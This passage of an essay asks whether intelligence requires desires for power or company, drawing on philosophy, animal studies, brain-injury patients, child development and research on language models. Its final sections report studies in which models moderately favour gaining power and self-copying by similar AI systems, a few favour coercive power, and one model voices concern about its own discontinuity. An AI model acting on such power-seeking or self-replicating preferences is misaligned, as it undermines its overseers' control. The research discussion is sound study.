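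In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig asks whether a second creature can help if a solitary one has no thoughts. The second creature's responses also have a chain of causes, and nothing about that creature alone picks out one of them. The two chains may also meet in more than one place. Two people looking at a table both respond to the table, its front surface and the lamp that lights it. Even a lone animal can see a rock, walk round it and bump into it, and these experiences have the rock in common. Davidson would say that somebody else has to group the experiences as responses to one rock. But if the animal cannot do this for itself, it is hard to see how a second animal with the same difficulty could do it for both.

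Many people regard one of Davidson's own thought experiments as an objection to his view. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by pure coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of Davidson. The Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that the Swampman cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them. He also held that it means nothing by its words and has no thoughts, because it did not learn a word like "house" through contact with houses.

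Most people find this hard to accept, because the Swampman could presumably play chess and fill in a tax return as well as Davidson could. If intelligence is an ability, the Swampman seems to have it from the start, without having learned anything from anyone. Davidson could say that the Swampman's moves are not really chess moves until it has a history. He allowed that an artificial or accidental creature could come to have thoughts, but it would need time to acquire the right causal connections with people and things.

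The Swampman lacks Davidson's history but has every disposition he had, including whatever made him pleased to see his friends. So if it cannot think, that is not because it lacks an inclination to seek company.

### Brandom on keeping score

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher influenced by Hegel and Wittgenstein, describes reasoning as a "game of giving and asking for reasons". The players keep score of one another's commitments (what they have to stand by) and entitlements (what they have good enough reasons to say).

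Suppose Anna tells Ben that the bank is closed on Monday. She is committed to that claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that Ben can't pay in a cheque at the counter that day, even if she hasn't thought of this. If she has seen a notice on the door, she is entitled to her claim. If Ben points out that the notice was last year's, she loses her entitlement and has to find another reason or take the claim back. Brandom thinks the meaning of a claim lies in these connections. A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things does not have the concept of red, because it cannot tell that whatever is red is coloured and not green.

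Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, applies Brandom's view to Dolores, a robot in the television series *Westworld* who rejects the goals her makers gave her and plans a revolt. According to Lo Presti, this view implies that Dolores does not think or reason, however well she classifies things and calculates risks, and that she is an enormously sophisticated photocell. To think, she would have to hold others to shared standards and recognise that they hold her to them.

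Like Minai's definition of general intelligence, this requires more than the ability to solve problems, and Lo Presti says an AI might far exceed people in that ability.

Lo Presti also quotes the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who thought that to see a being as a person is to see it and oneself as belonging to one community, with intentions of the form "we shall do this". This is closer to the need to belong than anything in Davidson, but it still concerns being a member rather than wanting to be one. Citizens who never wanted to join their country can accept that "we drive on the left", for example. Lo Presti adds that AI systems could not decide to stay out of every community of reasons, because nothing outside such a community would count as a decision. If that is right, a thinker is already a member before it can want to join, so wanting to join cannot be what makes it a member.

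### Vygotsky and Tomasello on how children learn to think

Psychologists have reached similar ideas by studying children. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who worked mainly in the 1920s and early 1930s, held that each higher mental ability appears twice, first between people and then inside the child. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and his mother takes this as a request and hands it to him. In time the reach becomes pointing, a movement he makes as a signal to her.

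Vygotsky explained silent thinking in the same way. Young children often talk themselves through a puzzle aloud, and he thought this talk gradually becomes silent verbal thought. When he put these children among deaf children, or among children who spoke another language, they talked to themselves much less. He took this to mean that they had not yet fully separated talking to themselves from talking to others.

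If Vygotsky is right, human children need other people to acquire verbal thought, but once they have acquired it, they can use it alone. An adult working out a proof by himself would still be benefiting from conversations he had when he was three.

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory does include a desire. He thinks human thinking is set apart by "shared intentionality", the ability and the motivation to pursue a goal or attend to something together, as "we". Chimpanzees understand that others have goals, and use this knowledge well when they compete. Human infants also point at things just to share their interest in them, usually by about their first birthday. Tomasello traces shared intentionality to ancestors who could not get enough food without working together. They had to see a task from a partner's side as well as their own and later, in larger groups, to justify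 themselves by standards that everybody accepted. He thinks objective reasoning grew out of these demands.

In an experiment that Tomasello published with Felix Warneken and Frances Chen in 2006, an adult stopped playing in the middle of a game for two. Children aged 18 and 24 months tried to get the adult to start again, but three young chimpanzees never did. The children seemed to want the partner as well as the result, which fits the idea that a social motive helps humans learn from others.

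This is a theory about causes, like the social brain hypothesis, which attributes the large brains of primates to the demands of living in groups. It supports a developmental claim about our species, but it does not make the motive part of what reasoning is. Something that could acquire perspective-taking and common standards in another way would not need the motive to get them. Among the philosophers, only Hegel claims that the desire is part of the kind of mind he describes.

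### Whether a language model takes part

A language model learned its language from an enormous community. It usually changes its answer when a user points out a mistake, and its developers adjust it according to what people approve of. Yet it has no evident desire to belong to any group. If thinkers only have to learn from others, and training counts as learning, a language model seems to qualify. Whether it takes part in shared practices is disputed.

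In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that a model does not take part in a conversation, though its output can enter one. Only people judge whether the output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it has no standing until somebody accepts it. To take part, the model would have to be open to challenge and punishment, and bear the consequences when others stop trusting it. Fenoglio says no behaviour could prove that a system meets this condition, because the condition concerns the system's position among others, not its abilities. More capable models would therefore be no closer to meeting it, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI such a position.

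*On General Language Understanding* (2023) raises a related practical worry. When a computer rejects an application, the applicant wants to know why, and who will take responsibility if the reasons are bad. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that language models only simulate assertions.

Others give the models a larger role. Fenoglio himself draws on the sociologist Elena Esposito, who holds that an algorithm can be a partner in communication without understanding anything, because communication succeeds when the receiver makes sense of it. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a middle position, according to Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*. Beatrice Fazi goes further, arguing that the models produce genuine language by combining material into coherent "worlds" of their own. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual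 Scheme* uses Davidson's work to dispute that such worlds could be separate from the one people share.

Fenoglio and Lo Presti both deny that a capable machine is automatically a participant, but they disagree about what would make it one. Fenoglio says that conventions language models develop among themselves count as norms only if people at some point treat them as norms. Lo Presti thinks that human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient. People could not turn AI systems into thinkers by treating them as thinkers, any more than they could turn cats into thinkers that way, but AI systems that held *one another* to common standards would have made themselves thinkers. Lo Presti's position seems easier to defend, since nobody outside humanity had to approve human conventions.

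Fenoglio's condition about consequences need not require a participant to want others to accept its word. One could argue that losing people's trust punishes only someone who minds losing it, but Brandom allows for penalties that consist only in a loss of standing. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right tree. The others might beat someone who breaks the rule, or they might bar him from the next festival. If they bar him, he has lost a right even if he hates festivals. Similarly, a model whose legal citations nobody accepts any longer has lost some standing, whether or not it minds.

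Even if a participant did have to care what others think, it could do so for practical reasons. A spy living under a false name cares whether her neighbours believe her. She gives them reasons, withdraws claims when they catch her out, and keeps track of what she has told to whom. She plays Brandom's game expertly, though she has no wish to stay among them.

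## Evidence from animals, brain injury and child development

The spy is fictional, and she presumably learned to talk from people who were fond of her. Real cases of intelligence without these desires are harder to find. They would be animals that solve problems well but don't seek company or rank, people who can still reason after losing their ordinary desires, or children who grow up clever without close ties to anyone. Biologists, neurologists and psychologists have studied animals and people close to each description, usually to answer some other question.

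### Octopuses and orangutans

Octopuses are probably the clearest case of intelligence in animals that mostly live alone. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen et al., 2026) reports that some octopuses use tools, navigate, solve problems and play. Veined octopuses in Indonesia carry coconut shell halves along the seafloor and later shelter inside them. Octopuses often die after breeding once, so the young usually have no parent to teach them and must learn to hunt and hide on their own. Cannibalism is common among cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, so octopus intelligence evolved separately from ours.

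Basava and colleagues read 3,933 papers and compared 79 species to find out what goes with a large brain in these animals, allowing for body size and how closely the species are related. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than species of the open water, by 0.58 standard deviations (a measure of how widely brain sizes vary), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 1.07. Species that live in groups had brains 0.26 standard deviations smaller than solitary ones, but the interval ran from 0.60 smaller to 0.17 larger, so there may be no difference. The researchers think the seafloor offers plenty of food to an animal that can learn how to get it, though they say a correlation cannot prove this.

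However, when Basava and colleagues separated out 11 species that tolerate others nearby without forming groups, these seemed to have somewhat larger brains than the rest. The researchers put little weight on this because the species are few and have little else in common.

Orangutans are better evidence than octopuses against the view that intelligence like ours requires social desires, because a defender of that view could object that octopuses are clever only by the standards of molluscs. Orangutans are great apes, and the adults spend most of their time alone. They make tools from sticks, and some on Sumatra use them to extract seeds from a fruit full of irritating hairs.

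But a young orangutan stays with its mother for about eight years and learns what to eat by watching her. The primatologist Carel van Schaik found that tool use was most common where wild orangutans spent more time together, apparently because the young had more to watch. Orangutans may also live apart because fruit is scarce, not because they want to. In zoos, where food is plentiful, they often seem content to share an enclosure. They are therefore good evidence that an adult ape can be clever with little company, but not that an ape could become clever without any or that it has no desire for company.

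### How well Zador and LeCun's examples hold up

In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun use elephants and orangutans to argue that dominance and intelligence need not go together. They say that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchs, and that female orangutans don't seek dominance, although the males of both species fight over mates. They suggest that if we had descended from either animal, we might think of intelligence as an aid to cooperation.

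Female Asian elephants keep company with one another but seem to compete little for dominance. In 2017 Shermin de Silva, Volker Schmid and George Wittemyer compared females in Sri Lanka with African savannah elephants in Kenya. The Sri Lankan elephants had less than a third as many contests over dominance, and the results did not put individuals in any consistent order, though older animals had a slight advantage. The Sri Lankan females often changed companions, so their groups were not tightly knit.

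The African females did have a hierarchy, but Zador and LeCun leave them out, even though the comparison helps their case more than the Asian elephants do alone. As far as anyone knows, the two species are about equally intelligent, so if intelligence by itself produced a drive for dominance, both should have shown it. De Silva and her colleagues had expected a weaker hierarchy in Sri Lanka because food there is more plentiful and reliable, so the elephants have less to compete for.

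Some macaque species enforce rank harshly, while others are much more tolerant. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) reports that the two groups differ in temperament but do about equally well at working out what others perceive or know. This is only one mental skill, though scheming would require it.

Zador and LeCun's argument is weaker for female orangutans. In 2014 researchers on Borneo saw a female, helped by a male, attack another female, who later died of her injuries. Such attacks seem to be very rare, but females do sometimes compete. The article's suggestion that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence also has exceptions. Among spotted hyenas, for example, females outrank males, even though adult males generally have more testosterone in their blood.

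### Whether large brains evolved for company

A few clever loners are compatible with the social brain hypothesis, since company may still be what usually makes a species clever. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he compared the size of primates' groups with the size of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is important for learning and memory. His measure was the neocortex ratio, CR, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the line that best fits the data, where N is the average group size:

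log N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log CR

Doubling the ratio on this line multiplies the expected group size by about ten (2^3.389). The ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in group size among 36 genera (groups of closely related species). The human ratio of 4.1 gives a group of about 148 people, with a 95 per cent interval of 100 to 231. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the popular idea that a person can keep up about 150 relationships.

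Dunbar argues that a primate has to keep track of who is friendly with whom, and that a group falls apart once it outgrows its members' capacity to do this. A species whose habitat favours larger groups will therefore need to evolve a larger neocortex. His 1992 paper found that neocortex size was related to group size but not to ecological factors.

As a doctoral student, Alex DeCasien began to doubt the social brain hypothesis when she found that two studies said to support it disagreed. She recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that one found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where several males and females live and mate together. She and her advisers collected data on more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies had used, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size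 could all be down to diet* (2017). After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, DeCasien, Williams and Higham found in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017) that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system helped to predict brain size. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often needs peeling, so finding and eating it may take more thought. It also supplies more energy than leaves, and brains use a lot of energy.

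Dunbar still defends his position in *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), where he says that all but five of more than 50 published analyses show that brain size predicts group size. He argues that his critics ask what limits brain size, which is obviously diet, whereas he asks what limits group size. He also says that primates fall into several grades, each with its own line relating brain size to group size, and that fitting one line through all of them makes the relationship look weaker than it is. On his account, group life favoured larger brains, which then required better food.

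The number of analyses on each side is not a very good guide to which side is right, since many of the older ones used only a few dozen species. The two sides have also measured different things. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that sociality is associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet is associated with brain size relative to the body. DeCasien and Dunbar could therefore both be right about what they measured.

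Later work suggests that diet and social life both matter. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, point out that the usual methods treat every species as if it had adapted immediately to its current way of life. A monkey whose ancestors began eating leaves only recently may still have a brain of the size typical of fruit-eaters. They therefore modelled brain size as evolving gradually towards the size that best suits a species' diet and mating system. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Brains were larger in species with more complex mating systems but not in those with larger groups, where they were if anything slightly smaller, mainly because of lemurs and their relatives.

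Grabowski and colleagues also interpret the effect of diet differently from DeCasien. They think leaf-eaters' brains shrank rather than that fruit-eaters' brains grew, perhaps because digesting leaves takes a large gut, which uses energy the brain would otherwise get. If so, the link between eating fruit and having a larger brain is weaker evidence about cleverness than it first seemed.

Outside primates, the results are even more mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social brain hypothesis by comparing wild fish of the same species. *Why big brains?* (2021) links primate brain size with both ecology and some measures of sociality, but in carnivores the data favour ecology. Basava and colleagues mention that solitary African mole-rats and reptiles have larger brains than those that live in groups. They also cite a review which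 found that sociality and cognitive ability tend to be positively correlated, though nearly all the evidence came from mammals and birds.

### What a correlation across species can show

Even if Dunbar is entirely right, his correlation would at most support the historical claim that social life helped make primates intelligent. That claim alone would not show that an intelligent mind must want company.

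Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) points out that the social and ecological theories both assume that the volume of the whole brain is a good measure of general mental ability. Group size is an equally rough guide to the desire for company. Wildebeest gather in enormous herds, where a lion is less likely to catch any one of them, and this need not involve anything like friendship. Dunbar's theory is about the ability to keep track of relationships, which is different from wanting them, just as an accountant may remember the affairs of 150 clients without wanting their company.

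A correlation also can't establish that something is necessary. Even if every primate species fell exactly on Dunbar's line, one intelligent, solitary animal of another kind would show that intelligence doesn't require living in groups. The octopus is therefore more relevant to this question than the dispute over fruit.

### Motive scores and measured intelligence

A different test would compare people with one another. If a desire for power or company were closely tied to intelligence, we might expect people with more of one to have more of the other.

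There is little direct evidence on whether power and affiliation motives, as scored from stories people write, correlate with intelligence. In *Assessment of Implicit Motives With a Research Version of the TAT* (Schultheiss and Brunstein, 2001), 428 German students wrote stories about six pictures, and 111 of them also filled in a personality questionnaire. Power and affiliation scores were almost unrelated to any of the five traits it measured. The most relevant trait is openness to experience, because open people tend to do somewhat better on intelligence tests. Openness correlated .04 with the power motive and −.18 with the affiliation motive, and the second correlation could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The students took no intelligence test, so these results are only a hint.

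In the same study, students who wrote longer stories scored higher on both power (r = .42) and affiliation (r = .28), because more words leave more room for scorable remarks. Fluent writers would therefore seem to want more power and more friends. Schultheiss and Brunstein removed this effect statistically before comparing the scores with anything else, and anyone testing for a link with intelligence would have to do the same.

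Other evidence is less direct. Zador and LeCun remark that people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us", but the smartest people are rare in any group. In 2004, the psychologist Timothy Judge and colleagues combined many studies and found a correlation of about .27 between intelligence and leadership. This modest correlation may mean only that clever people are better at getting or doing the job. Norman Li and Satoshi Kanazawa reported in 2016, from a survey of about 15,000 young Americans, that frequent contact with friends was associated with greater life satisfaction for most people but not for the most intelligent. The effect was small, and life satisfaction may depend on many things besides how much someone likes company.

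Even a perfect study of this kind could not show whether a person with none of these desires could be intelligent. Nearly everyone has some wish for influence and company, so a correlation of zero would show only that having more of these desires does not make a person more intelligent. Answering the main question requires studying people who have lost their desires.

### Patients who act only when asked

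In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients who had recovered from a coma or confusion caused by toxic damage to the brain. They could move almost normally and their intellectual function was normal, but left alone they did practically nothing. Patients with this condition, now called auto-activation deficit, may sit for hours without speaking, and when asked what they were thinking about, they often say "nothing". They don't usually seem bored or unhappy. Given a task or a question, they respond much as they did before the injury. Brain scans of the three patients showed damage on both sides to the globus pallidus, a structure deep in the brain that helps turn motives into action.

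The patients seem to have kept their intelligence while losing most of their drive, which gives some support to the view that the two are separate. They don't pursue rank or friends when left to themselves, but they can do arithmetic or explain a proverb when a doctor asks. Pinker could say that their reasoning still works and that only the mechanism for setting goals has failed.

One difficulty with this reading is that the patients may not have lost their desires. In 2008 Liane Schmidt, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gave 13 of these patients a handle to squeeze. When told how hard to squeeze, the patients did about as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease. When they could win money by squeezing harder, they squeezed about equally hard for small and large sums. Yet they sweated slightly more for the larger sums, as the other group did. Money apparently still mattered to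 them, but it no longer motivated them to act.

The other difficulty is that a patient who answers a question is doing what another person wants, which he may do out of courtesy or a lifelong habit of pleasing people. Either would be a remnant of the social motives he appears to have lost. The condition shows that an adult can reason well without *seeking* power or company, but all these patients learned to think before their injuries, so it doesn't show that a mind which had never wanted either would reason at all.

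### Patients who reason well and choose badly

One of Damasio's best-known patients, whom he and Paul Eslinger described in 1985 as EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour pressing on his frontal lobes when he was 35. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he put his savings into a business with a partner of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt, lost several jobs, and got divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing the menus, seating and atmosphere, and driving past each one to see how busy it was.

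EVR understood other people despite his difficulties. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him problems about social life, such as how to deal with a friend or predict what would follow from an awkward act, and he did as well as healthy people. Damasio recounts that one of his patients, after listing plenty of sensible options in such a session, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

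Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others designed a card game to reproduce this failure in the laboratory. Players draw from four decks. In two decks, every card wins $100, but large losses leave the player down $250 after ten cards. In the other two, every card wins only $50, but the losses are smaller and the player is up $250 after ten cards. Healthy players gradually move to the decks with the smaller prizes. Patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes tend to keep choosing the decks with the larger prizes. In a 1997 study, healthy players, but not the patients, began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

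According to Damasio's theory that feelings guide choice, these patients lack the feeling that would have warned them against a bad choice. Mitchell could add that an intelligence test sets the goal and usually supplies the options, so it doesn't measure the part of thinking that depends on feeling.

Two studies have challenged this interpretation of the card game. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely and found that healthy ones usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to prefer them, so they may not have needed a feeling to guide them. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noted that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to abandon an early preference for them. When they rearranged the cards so that losses appeared early, patients with the same kind of brain damage chose about as well as healthy people, so the patients'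 difficulty in the original game may have been changing their minds.

Still, the card game does not explain away EVR's failures in daily life. Someone who cannot choose a restaurant or a business partner has lost some ability to solve problems. Since intelligence here covers many kinds of task, it would be odd to call his intact just because his test scores were. Damasio has a good case that practical intelligence requires some way of weighing options properly. But nothing suggests that EVR had stopped wanting company or success. He remarried and went into business. He seems to have kept those desires but lost much of his ability to pursue them sensibly, so his case is not evidence that good judgement requires a desire for power or belonging.

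### Children in Bucharest

Only studies of children can show whether learning to think depends on a desire for company. Much of the older evidence came from orphanages, where children often did badly on intelligence tests. But they might have done badly anyway, because of poor health or because families had adopted the brighter babies first.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children at random. After communism fell in 1989, Romania still had many thousands of abandoned children in institutions and almost no foster care. The American researchers Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah and Nathan Fox set up and paid for foster homes. They studied 136 children from six institutions, aged between 6 and 31 months at the start, and assigned 68 to foster families and 68 to stay. Children in the second group could still leave later if a family was found, and many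 did. The researchers also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

Nelson and colleagues published the first main results in 2007. At four and a half years old, the average IQs were:

| Group | Average IQ |
|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 73 |
| Assigned to foster care | 81 |
| Always with their own families | 109 |

Because the children in the first two groups were assigned at random, foster care very probably caused the eight-point difference between them. The third group was not randomly assigned, so its higher score may partly reflect differences between the families. In 2022 Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported that at age 18 those assigned to foster care still scored about nine points higher than the other randomly assigned group, even though many in that group had by then spent years in families.

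Age at placement also seemed to matter. At three and a half, children who had moved before they were 18 months old scored about 94 on average, while those who had moved after 30 months scored about 80. The researchers did not randomly assign the age at which children moved, so this comparison is less secure than the main one.

The project is the best evidence that human children need close relationships for their intelligence to develop fully. It does not quite isolate the effect of attachment, the bond a young child forms with a caregiver, because a foster mother also talks to the child, plays with it, and notices when it is puzzled. A worker in one of the institutions might have had a dozen or more children to look after. Humphreys and colleagues found that better care and more secure attachment partly explained the gain in IQ, but the researchers had not randomly assigned either within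 the foster homes.

This result is also weak evidence about desire, because the project changed how much care the children received, not how much they wanted. A baby in an institution may long for company as much as any other baby and get very little. The lack of somebody to respond to them apparently held these children back. A child who had attentive parents but took little interest in them would be a better test of whether learning requires the desire for company.

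Some autistic children seem to have little interest in other people, and some of them do very well on intelligence tests. But Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar argued in 2019 that people often misread autistic behaviour, such as avoiding eye contact, as a lack of interest in others, and that many autistic people say they want friends. Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, is easier to interpret. People who have it are often extremely friendly, even to strangers, but usually have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. This shows that a strong desire for company is not enough to make somebody good at reasoning, though it may help children learn.

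Even if every human child had to want company in order to learn, this would support only a claim about how human intelligence develops. A lack of iodine in the womb and in early childhood also lowers IQ, but iodine is not part of intelligence. The Bucharest results likewise show only what a human brain needs while it is growing, although attachment, being a state of mind, looks more like a part of thinking than iodine does.

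### Why evolved animals can settle only some of these questions

The animals and people considered here are all products of natural selection. They can still provide evidence against a claim about all minds, because a counterexample counts regardless of how it arose. The octopus is probably an adequate counterexample to the claim about problem-solving in general, but not to a claim about human-level reasoning.

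The case of power is harder to judge. An octopus has no rank to gain, but it will fight for a den or a meal, so it wants power in the broad sense. The elephants and macaques show that the urge to outrank others can vary a great deal between species of similar intelligence, but not that it can disappear.

Finding a drive in every intelligent animal would prove much less than finding one intelligent animal without it. All animals, even those with hardly any intelligence, are disposed to feed themselves and avoid harm, and they would be whether or not thinking required it. Looking for an animal with no needs or feelings cannot test whether a mind must have *some* in order to think, because natural selection would have eliminated such an animal long before anyone could study it. Laplane's patients come closest to having none, and they depend on other people to get through the day.

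## Evidence from AI systems trained on human writing

Natural selection did not produce language models, and they now solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This ability is impressive by human standards, while an octopus's intelligence might be considered impressive only for a mollusc. If the model has no desire for power or company, then reasoning as well as a human expert does not require those desires.

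Language models did not evolve as people did, but they learned from human writing. A model that shows a desire for power may have picked it up from that writing, so the desire would be weak evidence that intelligence requires it. A capable model without the desire would be better evidence that intelligence does not require it, especially since its training gave it so many examples to copy.

### Whether models absorb human motives or only predict them

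Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, and then to play one character, a helpful assistant. On one view, models absorb human motives during the first stage. To predict the next chapter of a novel about an ambitious minister, a model has to represent what ambition makes people do. If a user later puts the model in a similar situation, with a rival it could get rid of, what it learned about ambition may guide its behaviour.

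The opposing view is that a model can predict a motive without having it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. They compare a model in training to someone shut in a box with trillions of examples of alien conversation. That person could learn to predict the next remark without becoming anything like an alien.

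*Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025; revised in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*) gives a different reason for doubting that models have desires of their own. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that training adjusts a model to do better at tasks and does not score it on its own survival. An animal must act to stay alive, but a model can sit unused on a disk for a year without harm. By default, models apply their abilities when somebody gives them a task or a role. Many AI products also consist of several models that start up for one job and then stop, so there is no lasting individual to preserve. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Drexler describes intelligence as a resource rather than an entity.

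Drexler accepts that models sometimes act as if they wanted power or survival, and attributes much of this to a "mimicry channel" from human writing. He thinks these patterns depend on context and that developers can change them, unlike the drives around which evolution organised every animal. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) likewise questions whether people should reason about AI as if it had preferences.

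The comparison with drunkenness works best for a system that only makes predictions. Many models now also send emails, run programs and move files. If an actor playing a drunk drives a real car through a real street, the pedestrians are in danger however sober he is. A model that continues a story about a scheming machine can do real harm in the same way. Still, the actor can stop when the scene ends, and someone who is drunk cannot. To find out whether a model wants something, researchers therefore need to know what would make the behaviour stop:

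- A final desire should survive a change of role, and continue when it serves no other goal.
- An instrumental desire should disappear along with the goal it serves.
- Behaviour that belongs to a role should change when the prompt describes a different character.
- Obedience should follow the instructions, whatever they are.

### Asking models about their motives

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models, which included GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, were already old by 2026. They gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining computer code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion. When the researchers asked again, the two sets of ratings correlated at .88 on average.

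The ratings also predicted behaviour. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model, at .33 to .41. That correlation may partly reflect ability, since the models gave some tasks low ratings because they could not do them, and their work on those tasks would also be judged poor.

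When the researchers added a promise of $1,000 for completing a task, the models reported more motivation and chose that task more often, although nobody was going to pay them. In four of the five models, a threat to take money away had a stronger effect than a promise of the same amount, as is common in people. The models seem to have learned how people respond to money without having any use for it themselves.

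Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people to rate 60 of the tasks. Some judged how motivated a typical human would be to do them, and others judged how motivated a typical AI would be. The models' ratings correlated at .47 with what people expected of humans and .39 with what they expected of AI. For example, the models gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which people expected of humans but not of AI. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they had motivation, but make no claim about an inner state. They did not measure desires for power or companionship separately.

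In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) studied something closer to the need to belong. They gave 32 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to study adults' close relationships. Half of its 36 items measure anxiety about rejection and half measure discomfort with closeness, all on a scale from 1 to 7. Based on their answers, 26 models counted as "secure", meaning low on both, and the other six counted as anxious about rejection but comfortable with closeness.

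The researchers then told two of the models what kind of partner to be. Without such instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored 3.2 for anxiety and 2.5 for discomfort with closeness. It scored 6.6 and 6.8 when told to be fearful, and 1.6 and 1.3 when told to be secure. When it played a dismissive partner, the average rating of its conversations fell from 3.87 to 2.31 out of 5. People can play a part too, but someone who fears rejection does not stop fearing it because a stranger asks her to, so these scores look like features of a role.

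McClelland adopted picture stories to avoid relying on what people say about their own motives. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each write 63 stories about seven pictures, including one of a figure huddled on the floor near a gun. Four language models scored the stories on eight scales from 1 to 7. The stories scored highest, about 6.3, on scales such as understanding why people act as they do. They averaged about 6 for emotional investment in relationships and between 4.9 and 5.5 for self-esteem, moral commitment and the handling of aggression.

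None of these scales measures the power or affiliation motive. A story scores high on investment in relationships if its characters value one another, and a writer can describe such characters without wanting friends. Researchers could score the same stories for power and affiliation, but the results would be hard to interpret. The method works for people because their own motives affect their stories, as when hungry people write more about food. A model writes the sort of thing that people write, so its stories about ambition may reflect only the motives of the people whose writing it learned from.

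Some of what models say about themselves sounds like loneliness. In April 2026, Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Sent Claude to Therapy*, by AI Apps for Authors, reports that a psychiatrist who held sessions with the model called it probably the most psychologically settled that Anthropic had trained, but described a concern with "aloneness and discontinuity of itself". If the model minded being alone, that would be something like a need to belong. But a therapist's questions invite this kind of talk, and the model could have learned it from novels, where robots have spoken this way for decades. A model seeking company when nobody had raised the subject would be stronger evidence.

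### Choices between imagined futures

Instead of asking models to describe their motives, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes in all, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then looked for scores that would explain the choices. They assumed that a model's score for an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, so that the probability of its choosing *x* over *y* is

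P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here μ is the average score of an outcome, σ² measures how much the score varies, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average scores one point apart and each σ² is 1, the model should choose the higher-scoring one about 76 per cent of the time.

Scores of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. An example of such a contradiction is preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. In the largest models, preferences were circular in this way for fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options.

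Mazeika and colleagues looked for a desire for power by rating how much power each outcome would give an AI and comparing these ratings with the models' scores for the outcomes. Most models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion. This preference was no stronger in models that did better on a broad test of knowledge. More capable models tended to be more averse to power gained by coercion, although a few still favoured it. Models also moderately favoured outcomes in which similar AI systems copied themselves.

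A model might favour power only because it is useful. The researchers showed that models can value things as means to an end, using 20 small scenarios in which each of two situations might lead to a good or a bad result. Larger models tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to end well. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. These results don't establish whether models value power as a means.

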